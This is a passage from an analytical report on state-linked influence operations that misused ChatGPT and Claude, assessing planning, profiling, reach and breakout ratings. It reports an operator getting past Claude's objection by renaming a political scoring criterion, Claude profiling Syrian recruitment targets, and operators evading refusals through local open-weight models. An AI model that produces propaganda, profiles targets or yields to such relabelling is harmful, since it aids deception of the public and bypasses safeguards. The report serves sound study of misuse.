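The same users also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They posed as immigrants in the United States and asked ChatGPT for messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI considered this a new tactic. It's indirect in a different way from the electricity posts, because the criticism would reach the public through a real person with a following. The operators' work reports, which ChatGPT helped write, also proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, and combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements. The operators could learn from the results of such tests, but OpenAI doesn't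 describe the model deciding what to change.

Another group of users, in a cluster that OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", used language typical of China's public security system. One of them called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for people or accounts that flood a discussion. They wanted posts that presented US policy on tariffs, rare earths, AI and 5G as a bid for technological dominance. The users, rather than the model, decided that cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping or any image of China.

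A user who probably worked from Russia had ChatGPT write an article arguing that the president of Angola deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and said the purpose was to antagonise Trump's team. Readers would have seen only praise for Angola's president. The user sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and detailed edits, attributing them to a manager, so this was an office with human editors. Its articles appeared on several African news sites under the name of a Norwegian-trained scholar who doesn't seem to exist.

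OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar choice by operators from China, who posted in English about Vietnam's supposed damage to the environment in the South China Sea, parts of which both countries claim. These operators did ask ChatGPT for modest strategic advice on how to start a TikTok challenge and get other people to post under #MyImmigrantStory, an established hashtag. ChatGPT suggested an idea for a post, wrote it and recommended music and pictures. OpenAI concluded that using AI for research made the operators' work more convenient but didn't necessarily let them do anything new.

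Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, came closer to using AI for whole campaigns. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could sell, including a supposed investigative journalism website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. The user also asked for help editing a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. Other prompts covered an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the electoral processes of Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

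These were sales documents, and OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched them. The social media posts that Rybar's users generated did spread widely, mostly because of who posted them. For the proposals, ChatGPT edited and translated text and supplied reference information. Inflaming a protest in Madagascar would have depended on the local agents, who still had to be recruited.

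Anthropic saw the same division of labour in two African cases. In Kenya, an operator who had already chosen the messages and hashtags had Claude write batches of 50 tweets, many praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator behind the local radio scripts reused templates and standing instructions, so Anthropic inferred that most of the planning had happened offline.

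### Modelling the audience

The Malaysian platform, which had voter profiles for every constituency, is the clearest case of an operator using AI to describe a whole electorate. Anthropic reports that the platform's makers used Claude to build the profiling system, which drew on millions of voter records and focused on race, religion and royalty.

Anyone who follows Malaysian politics could have named those three subjects. The system could add a map of where each one mattered most, which would help an operator distribute posts but not discover an unnoticed grievance. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the makers tested whether the profiles predicted anyone's reactions. The platform was also a commercial product, not clearly a state one. At least one request served the sitting prime minister's interests, and the makers sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but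 Anthropic found no evidence that they got it.

A surveillance product that Anthropic came across in June 2026 went beyond describing people and recommended what to tell them. Its makers, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company called S2T, had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf into six groups, such as clerical, rural and young. The resulting briefings, written in formal Arabic, described the mood of each Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. A government that followed such a briefing would be letting software choose, or at least propose, its message. Anthropic banned the account while the product was still a pilot and found no evidence that anyone had used the product's later stages on real targets.

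The most detailed modelling was of individuals. A user whom Anthropic tied to the Chinese government, perhaps as a contractor, was trying to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters there. Claude turned messages from monitored chat groups into profiles and rated how approachable each person seemed. The user, who knew no Arabic, also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked drafts for dialect and for fit with the target's psychology. Claude refused some of the most serious requests, including covert interrogation.

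This is target modelling in almost exactly Lefebvre's sense, and the AI seems to have really helped, since the user could hardly have held those conversations alone. But recruiting an informant is easier for a model than swaying public opinion, because the target replies and the operator can see when a guess about them is wrong.

### Organising the work

Iranian institutions made the most extensive use of AI for planning that any company has reported. Anthropic removed three accounts. One belonged to someone in the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry, another to a propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" room from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users asked Claude for campaign plans, doctrine manuals, fictional personas, databases of targets and schedules for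 amplifying posts. One set of documents laid out a nine-part international influence programme, and another contained plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader.

Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. That saving in labour is plausible, but it doesn't mean the plans were good. Elaborate documents can impress a ministry without persuading a foreign public, as with the Social Design Agency. Much of the Iranian material that Anthropic could see being shared was on domestic platforms, in channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards.

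All three institutions tied their work to "explanatory jihad", an established state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty, so their purpose didn't come from Claude. They also knew what kind of concealment they wanted. The user at the culture ministry wrote that Iran's cultural attachés were "not to be the narrator, but the director". It's less clear whether the users or Claude picked the themes within each campaign. A user who asks for a nine-part plan may receive several ideas that nobody in the office had thought of, and Anthropic hasn't published the exchanges that would show who suggested what.

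An operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows how a standing file can take over much of the coordination. The user gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a doctrine file, which described the mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The Muslim Brotherhood is an Islamist movement that the UAE government opposes. Because the system loaded the file in hundreds of sessions, the user didn't have to explain the aim again, and one person could keep five lines of work consistent:

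- a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one
- testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council
- files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament
- dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

The testimony fits the definition of an indirect campaign better than anything else in the companies' reports. It was ostensibly about human rights in Sudan and appeared to come from independent Sudanese witnesses, and the user specified that neither speech should mention the UAE. The strategic aim was in the doctrine file. The testimony was also meant to influence a decision by persuading a few dozen diplomats and officials, a shorter route than persuading a large public. In Lefebvre's terms, the user wanted to change what the UN believed about Sudan by choosing who appeared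 to be giving the testimony.

Again the strategy came from a person, or at least from a file that already existed, and Claude turned it into speeches, briefings and profiles. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended recipients, although it says elsewhere in the same report that ghost-written testimony was delivered at a live session of the council.

The operator in the Central African Republic also used Claude to help manage staff. Claude wrote employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political part of the scoring, the operator gave that part a neutral name and kept it. A small team that spends less time on management can run more campaigns at once.

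### GoLaxy's claims

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, claims to have built a single system that does nearly all of this. According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a security researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what looked like GoLaxy's internal files. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin, was "very skeptical" of the files before studying them. The university later released them as an archive, and Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* presents them as evidence of large-scale, AI-driven propaganda.

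GoLaxy's system is called GoPro, short for Smart Propaganda System. The company says it follows political debates, builds psychological profiles from social media, and writes replies in the voices of invented people, each suited to a particular target. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the files mention profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, where all those listed are Republicans, and of more than 2,000 other American public figures. The files don't show how detailed the profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

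The campaigns described in the files are less impressive than the system. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for the government's policy. The government later dropped that policy because of public opposition. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and promoted the view that few people minded the 2020 national security law.

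Taiwan is the most relevant case. In December 2023, shortly before a presidential election, GoLaxy recommended specific messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. The files don't show whether software or an analyst made the recommendations, or whether GoLaxy wrote or distributed any of the messages. The party Beijing opposed kept power but in a weaker position, and former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort had any effect.

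Most of the leaked GoLaxy files are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so many may describe technology much weaker than today's. The New York Times traces GoLaxy's use of DeepSeek to the company's website, not to a leaked plan. The Record's article therefore combines evidence from different times when it describes DeepSeek running thousands of custom-made personas. That description may be accurate for 2025, but the older campaigns aren't evidence for it.

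GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work on elections. The denial is hard to believe in full, because the company removed references to its government work from its website after reporters contacted it, and former US officials told The New York Times that American intelligence had confirmed its partnerships with Chinese security agencies. But GoLaxy was describing its own product to potential clients and may have exaggerated, and Benson (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, still writes that the firm "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence.

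The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large industry of Chinese companies that monitor and manage public opinion for profit. Most of their work is in China. The Communist Party turned to them because its own institutions couldn't control online discussion on the scale it wanted. Companies competing for these contracts have a strong incentive to promise a system for understanding and steering whole populations. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations and thinks GoLaxy is very important, still doubts that China can do everything it claims.

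### What US special operations forces want

The US military has asked for something very similar. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technologies that Special Operations Command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list includes groups of AI agents with specialised roles that would collect and analyse online discussion, and reply with messages that suit the command's objectives. The system would "suppress dissenting arguments". It would also look into the profiles of people who try to discredit the command's messages, and use what it finds to write messages aimed at them.

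The list describes planning more explicitly than any part of the GoLaxy files quoted in English. Officers would use AI agents to "brainstorm and test operational campaigns against agent-based replicas of individuals and groups". For larger audiences, the command wants "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which to test scenarios. In reflexive control terms, it is asking for a system that produces Tyx for a whole country.

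Nothing in the document suggests that the command already has such models, and research on simulated societies gives little reason to think it could buy reliable ones soon. Dan Lessard, a spokesperson, said the command requires human oversight of its AI and doesn't target the American public. If that is true, a person would approve the surface issue, though perhaps from a list drawn up by software.

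Interest in the idea predates current chatbots. In 2020 General Richard Clarke, who then led the command, said it would need AI to understand how an adversary and a population were thinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), published by the Joint Special Operations University, urges special forces to build AI into their influence doctrine. "Military information support operations" was for years the Pentagon's name for this work. The Department of War memorandum *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* restores the older name without changing the meaning.

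William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on the same scale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, answered that a tool for defence can be used in exactly the same way for attack. The covert campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines supports Khlaaf's worry, because it began as an effort to fight back against China. Jonathan Braga, then the general commanding special operations in the Pacific, pressed for it.

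Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, expects AI to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", because officers who know little about a country will rely on a model whose answers match what they want to hear. The Social Design Agency's planners deceived themselves in that way without AI. Answers that confirm a planner's views could make the problem worse, while answers that contradict those views with good local evidence would be very useful. The kind of answers an office gets may depend as much on how its staff ask questions as on the model.

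### The limits of AI companies' reports

Some operators move between AI services, so a company may see only part of a campaign. The Russian user who promoted Angola's president used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI, which had already dealt with the same activity on its own platform. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back for help polishing a status report. If the user had polished it elsewhere, OpenAI's records would show only the refused request, and the refusal would appear to have stopped the campaign.

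Operators can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The user in the Takaichi case said teams in one Chinese province had experimented with running DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 locally, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

This could distort estimates of what operators use AI for. Suppose 100 operators use AI to choose a strategy and another 100 use it to write posts. Planning requests reveal more and are refused more often, so perhaps 80 of the planners run a model locally, but only 20 of the writers do. The companies could then find at most 20 planners and 80 writers, and operators would seem four times as likely to use AI for writing as for planning, even though the real numbers were equal.

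Some evidence suggests the distortion is not that strong. Iranian officials got around a block on their country to plan on Claude, and named their own institutions while doing it. The UAE's operator kept a whole doctrine on Claude. Operators that careless, or that keen to use the better model, will keep appearing in company records, but more disciplined services probably won't.

The companies also select what they publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, so its reports probably exaggerate how sophisticated the average user is. OpenAI calls its findings on Chinese government users a "limited snapshot", which apparently shows use by individuals rather than by institutions that had adopted ChatGPT. Across its cases, OpenAI found that operators more often added AI to their existing routines than built new ones around it.

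Much of the most interesting evidence is what operators wrote about themselves, and they may have been boasting. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views that nobody has verified. The user in the Takaichi case claimed that 300 people in a single province worked on such operations, using more than 100 tactics. That claim comes from a single account, and the user's job included writing reports for superiors.

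Some of this user's claims hold up well, though. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs that operators had made for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported just such a hoax in 2023. The user also named a website that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage, the network that attacked Lynas. The user reported weak results too, which someone who only wanted to impress a superior would have left out. Of more than 50,000 posts that the user's unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

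OpenAI has a stake in this case because it depends on data centres and because accounts that it connected to the "Tech and Tariffs" users were spreading a false story about its customers' data. It disclosed the attack on itself, rated the activity as having failed to spread, and acknowledged that people already had real concerns about energy prices. Outside researchers should still be able to check a company's finding that its critics have foreign support.

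Outside checks can change an AI company's assessment of a campaign. OpenAI at first said that a Russian operation called Stop News had formed partnerships with British websites. Viginum, the French agency, and independent researchers then showed that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to add material without permission, and OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation. Researchers could check this because the websites were public, but they can't check a conversation in which a user planned a campaign.

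The companies could answer the main question about planning without publishing whole conversations. For each case, they would need to report whether the surface issue first appeared in the user's prompt or in the model's reply, and whether the user then adopted it. They could also disclose how often a user changed a plan after receiving the model's warning that it wouldn't work.

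## Measured reach and effect of covert campaigns

A covert campaign can reach people without changing their opinions, or change their opinions without affecting any decision. Reach is the easiest to measure, because platforms count views and news articles usually stay online. Measuring a change of opinion requires surveying the same people before and after they see the material. Changes in decisions are harder still to measure, because researchers need a record of why an official acted, and few officials would record that a fake story had persuaded them.

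### Russian posts and American voters in 2016

The best evidence on how covert campaigns affect opinion comes from one run without today's AI. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,496 American Twitter users who answered surveys between April 2016 and the eve of that year's presidential election. The researchers matched each person's answers to the posts in their feed, including posts from the Internet Research Agency's fake accounts. The polling firm YouGov separately recorded how each person voted.

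The study counted people as exposed if a Russian post appeared in their feed, whether or not they read it. By that measure, the agency reached about 63% of American Twitter users, or roughly 32 million people. Most of the posts arrived because someone the user followed had retweeted them.

1% of the users received 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month before the election, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median user saw none. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

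Eady and colleagues then compared each person's first and last answers about eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, and about how far apart the two candidates seemed. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts and changes in those answers.

They found none for voting either. The central estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. These figures apply only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, so the top of the range comes to a rise of about 0.16 points across the whole electorate. If every extra Trump voter would otherwise have chosen Hillary Clinton, that would shift the margin by about 0.33 points. To win, Clinton needed three states that Trump carried by up to 0.77 points, more than twice that shift. This comparison assumes that Twitter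 users voted at the same rate as everyone else and that those states were typical.

The study could rule out an effect above 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of its 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation. It would therefore probably have detected an effect as large as that of the open persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' chatbot experiment, which moved opinion by 0.36. But it could not have distinguished the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion by the same chatbot (0.034) from no effect.

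An earlier study reached a similar result with weaker data. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017* (2020), Christopher Bail and colleagues followed 1,239 people over one month and found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted most were heavy Twitter users with a strong interest in politics, and their networks already agreed with them. The data came from a year after the election, when Twitter had removed many of the accounts.

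### What an average can hide

An average effect can be close to zero even if a few people change a great deal. If 15 people, one per cent of Eady and colleagues' sample, had each moved 20 points on a 100-point scale, the sample's average would have moved by 0.2 points, too little for a survey of this size to detect. The researchers note that their estimates depend heavily on the most exposed people, but 15 people is a small sample. Heavy exposure was also concentrated among strong Republicans, who were the wrong audience for the part of the agency's plan that aimed to discourage black people from voting.

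Relying on national surveys leaves a serious gap in judging indirect campaigns. A campaign to delay a factory may need only 200 angry residents, and a national survey would probably include none of them.

A campaign can also affect people who never see its posts. A journalist may repeat a false claim, or a government may react when it learns that a foreign state is interfering. Eady and colleagues call these effects "second-order" and don't rule them out. Their data also leave out Facebook, images and video, and the hacking of politicians' emails.

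These objections are fair, but they only leave open the possibility that the agency succeeded by another route. Showing that it did would require identifying the officials or journalists it influenced and what they did differently. This is sometimes possible for a second-order effect, because the reaction is public, but it is still hard to show that the sponsor wanted that reaction.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

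*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, is a rare comparison of propaganda made with and without AI. It examines articles that a Russia-linked website posing as an American news outlet published before and after it began using a language model. The site published more after the change and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

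This comparison of one team with its own past is stronger evidence that AI increased production than an investigator's impression that AI saved somebody work. But other things at the site, such as its budget or staff, may have changed in the same months.

The experiment also showed people the articles directly, so it couldn't test whether anyone would have found them. A site that doubles its output will double its audience if each new article gets as many readers as the old ones did, but if the number of visitors is fixed, they may just be spread over more articles. The result depends on search engines, social media and other outlets, which better writing can influence only to some extent.

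### Operation "Dark Clark"

Of the operations OpenAI has reported, the one with the furthest reach used AI mainly for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, a think tank for Latin America. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that it was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five.

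The accounts belonged to people in Russia who wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They mostly asked ChatGPT to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI couldn't identify. The reports covered wage scales and whom to hire or fire, which suggested to OpenAI that the writers controlled the think tank.

The think tank did real work, producing more than 60 articles according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that it presented itself as a centre for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on the region's relations with India. It recruited local staff, who wrote much of the material themselves and apparently had no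 idea that they worked for Russians. Research on Indian migrants has no obvious benefit for Moscow, but an institute with honest employees and a list of publications would be useful cover for later work.

The operation's widest success began in May 2026. By the operators' own account, they emailed schools in Lima, Peru, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, a wartime nationalist, but many Poles hate him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. Some schools sent back photographs. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian news report confirming that at least one event took place. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed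 support for Bandera.

In Ecuador, the operators spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. A TikTok video there claimed the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, which prompted a fact-check in March. In Bolivia in May, during anti-government protests, the operators released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

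The Bolivian recording is the most indirect of these. Residents would have heard a threat to their water, with no mention of Russia or Ukraine. But no published document identifies what decision the operators wanted from Bolivia, so they may have meant it only to add to the unrest. The Bandera story was openly about Ukraine and drew on a decades-old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians that had nothing to do with Peruvian schools.

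The operators used ChatGPT to help make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, some of which circulated online. This was a minority of their work, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the idea for the school hoax came from ChatGPT.

The Category Five rating warrants caution because, according to NPR, it rests on a political figure's public response. A far-right politician who wants to keep Bandera's admirers out of the country probably needed little persuading. The operators also took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI could confirm that matching news stories existed, which is good evidence of reach.

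### Decisions that followed

The Lima hoax is unusual because it clearly changed what somebody did. At least one school held an event that it almost certainly would not have held otherwise, and the cause is easy to trace because the instruction came in an email. The operators impersonated an authority that schools normally obey, which let them skip most of the steps of an influence campaign, including persuading the public.

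In Lefebvre's terms, they changed the schools' picture of the situation and relied on a rule the schools already followed, which was to do what the education authority told them. A planner wouldn't need a simulated population to come up with such a simple model of the target.

The Bolivian government's denial was also a decision, though a defensive one. Officials would have preferred to say nothing, but the recording forced them to spend time and attention responding. That is a small effect compared with declaring a state of emergency or changing a water policy. The denial may have calmed people, or it may have spread the rumour to people who had missed it.

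The Polish politician's proposal had not become policy. Even if Poland later adopts such a ban, the hoax would be only one possible cause, because the dispute over Bandera long predates it. To link the ban to the hoax, an analyst would have to show that Polish officials cited the Peruvian story, or that the proposal gained support soon after the story appeared.

An indirect campaign would be much harder to trace, because a county board's minutes would record anger about power bills but not how many complaints came from real people.

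### Articles in real outlets

OpenAI's October report also describes an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", that placed articles in real publications by pitching them to editors. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran war and draft the pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The activity looked like the work of a commercial firm, but OpenAI couldn't identify the firm or its client.

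OpenAI rated the articles Category Four. Some outlets had large audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but follower counts don't show how many people read a particular article, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The type of placement also varied widely. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles under four invented names and later removed the author pages. On Daily Kos, an American site, the operators used a community section where anyone can post without review.

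This operation is the most likely case of AI improving a campaign's distribution. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University and one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought they would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. If he is right, AI not only made the articles cheaper but also helped them get past editors who would have rejected clumsy English. A sponsor could also have hired a fluent writer, so the size of the gain depends on how easily a sanctioned country's propagandists could find one.

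A think tank can make itself look credible by using other people's work and names, without persuading any editors. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of the articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

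Fortune (2026) found that some of the experts the institute listed had died before it was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute rejects the charge that it isn't a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

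ChatGPT wrote the institute's promotional posts and replies to other people's posts, but few people viewed them. Related Telegram channels, some with logos that the operators made with ChatGPT, had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The website, the elaborate part of the operation, relied more on copying than on AI. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the low end of Category Three.

The pro-Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic had its own radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The research project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017. According to Anthropic, the operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast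 the content daily and local news outlets carried it.

Claude wrote scripts for that station, but the station had been on the air for years before Claude could have written any, so its audience is poor evidence of what AI adds. The same is true of the audiences reached by four people Anthropic caught using Claude to prepare stories for Russian state media such as RT and Sputnik. The published material that Anthropic could match to their output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text broadcast on television.

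### Breakout categories and AI's role

The table compares operations using OpenAI's and Anthropic's own ratings. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated one of the two Chinese campaigns of June 2026 a One and the other a Two. OpenAI gave "Tech and Tariffs" the One, so the Two is presumably for the posts about data centres.

| Operation | Category | Main route to an audience | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
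| Dark Clark, Russia | Five | Forged email, fake recordings, news outlets | Mostly internal reports; some fakes |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran: articles | Four | Editors of real outlets | Polished articles, drafted pitches |
| Central African radio, Russia | Four | FM station founded in 2017 | Scripts, contracts, staff scores |
| No Bell, Russia | Low Four | African news sites | Articles and posts |
| Trolling Stone, several countries | Low Four | Regional news sites in Argentina | Articles and comments |
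| Rybar, Russia | High Three | Accounts with large followings | Posts, comments, sales proposals |
| Iranian institutions | Three | Friendly channels, mostly domestic | Campaign plans, manuals, content |
| UAE operation | Three | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Briefings, testimony, profiles |
| Burke Institute, Russia | Low Three | Own website and Telegram channels | Promotional posts, logos |
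| Malaysian platform | Two | About 1,000 fake accounts | Voter profiles, software, rewritten news |
| French advertising agency | Two | About 70 fake news sites | Thousands of articles |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran: comments | Two | Social media | Comments |
| Data centre posts, China | Two | Fake American accounts | Comments and comic strips |
| Tech and Tariffs, China | One | Fake accounts on one platform | Comments and cartoons |
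| Kenyan tweets | One | Fake accounts on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets |

Campaigns that used AI more heavily did not get higher ratings. Dark Clark, which used AI mostly to write to the boss, got a Five. The Iranian institutions and the UAE's operator, which made the most use of AI for planning and coordination, got a Three, and the Malaysian platform with its voter profiles got a Two.

Two other campaigns in the table also did poorly on social media and owe their rating to articles on news sites. "No Bell" is OpenAI's name for the Russian office that promoted Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage. Its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions.

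From the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, OpenAI concluded that operations that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

That is partly true by definition. The Breakout Scale gives a Four for reaching mainstream media, so an operation with an article in a regional newspaper outranks one that stays on social media, regardless of how many people see either. Trolling Stone was rated a low Four and Rybar a high Three, but given Rybar's large following, many more people probably saw its posts than saw the articles about Rudnev. Comparing actual audiences would be more convincing, but the companies rarely have readership figures for news sites.

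The ratings have risen since OpenAI began publishing them. Its first report on influence operations, in 2024, included no operation rated above Category Two, according to The Decoder. Better models may have contributed to the rise, as Linvill suggests for the Iranian articles. But the operation OpenAI rated highest used AI least for its public content, and Secondary Infektion had reached Category Five in 2019 without a chatbot. OpenAI may also have become better at following an operation after its content leaves ChatGPT.

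### Followers, outlets and luck

Comparisons within one operation avoid some of these problems because the operators, aim and AI model stay the same. In Bogus Bylines, for example, the operators used ChatGPT for both articles and batches of comments. The articles reached Category Four, while the comments stayed at Category Two.

A user in the Rybar network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different accounts on X. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

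The figures support that, though follower counts don't explain the whole gap. The first account had about 730 times as many followers as the second, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, or between three and four times as many per follower. Better wording, sharing by the larger account's followers, or luck may explain the difference, but six tweets are too few to tell.

A channel's views can vary widely from video to video even when its follower count hardly changes. Stop News, the Russian operation whose rating OpenAI later lowered, had a TikTok channel with an AI newsreader and about 1,900 followers. According to OpenAI, the channel's most-viewed video got 63,300 views, more than 700 times as many as the 87 for its least-viewed, though both had the same kind of presenter. A platform's recommendations can evidently give a small channel a large audience for one video. An operator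 who can produce hundreds of cheap videos has more chances of reaching such an audience. This is one way AI could improve distribution without adding followers.

A video with 63,300 viewers isn't necessarily influential. OpenAI saw no evidence that people had re-shared the operation's videos or that the media had cited them. A planner hoping to affect a particular county would also need those viewers to live there.

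Distribution explains the reach of these operations better than AI does, though AI can affect distribution. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said in 2024 that operators without a credible way to get content in front of people are "going to struggle" (Michigan Public, 2024). Since then, AI-written pitches have helped at least one team get past editors. There is much less evidence that AI has helped anyone acquire a radio station or a large, loyal following.

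### Why these cases can't settle uplift

Every operation in the table used AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting on misuse of their own models. Without a comparable group of operations that didn't use AI, the table can't show how much difference AI made. Comparisons within a single operation have the same limit. ChatGPT generated all of Rybar's matching tweets, so they can show the effect of an account's size but not what human-written tweets would have achieved.

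Comparing campaigns that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly could make AI look harmful even when it helps. Suppose well-connected teams get into the mainstream press 50% of the time without AI and 55% with it, while amateurs succeed 2% of the time without AI and 4% with it. If the amateurs use AI for everything and the well-connected teams use it only for paperwork, heavy users will succeed 4% of the time and light users 50%, even though AI doubled the amateurs' chances.

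The companies' enforcement also skews the comparison in the same direction. An operation that plans and writes everything on Claude is easier for Anthropic to detect than one that only drafts staff reports there. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. Some heavy users may therefore have low ratings because they were banned early, and nobody knows how large an audience they would have built otherwise.

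Researchers could extend the method of Wack and colleagues, who counted a site's articles before and after it adopted AI, by also tracking the site's visitors, links from real outlets and shares by real people. They could compare these measures with those of similar sites that kept human writers over the same months, to avoid mistaking the effect of a busy news season for an effect of AI.

Bans offer a second opportunity to measure how AI affects a campaign. When an AI company removes an operation's accounts, the operators lose that model on a known date, and platforms could check whether the campaign's output and reach fall compared with campaigns that kept their access. This comparison would underestimate the effect if operators quickly moved to another model, as they often can. It would also mainly measure the model's help with writing and organisation. To measure the value of AI planning,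 researchers would need to know which decisions the model made before the ban, and only the AI company has those records.

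## How an indirect campaign could be detected

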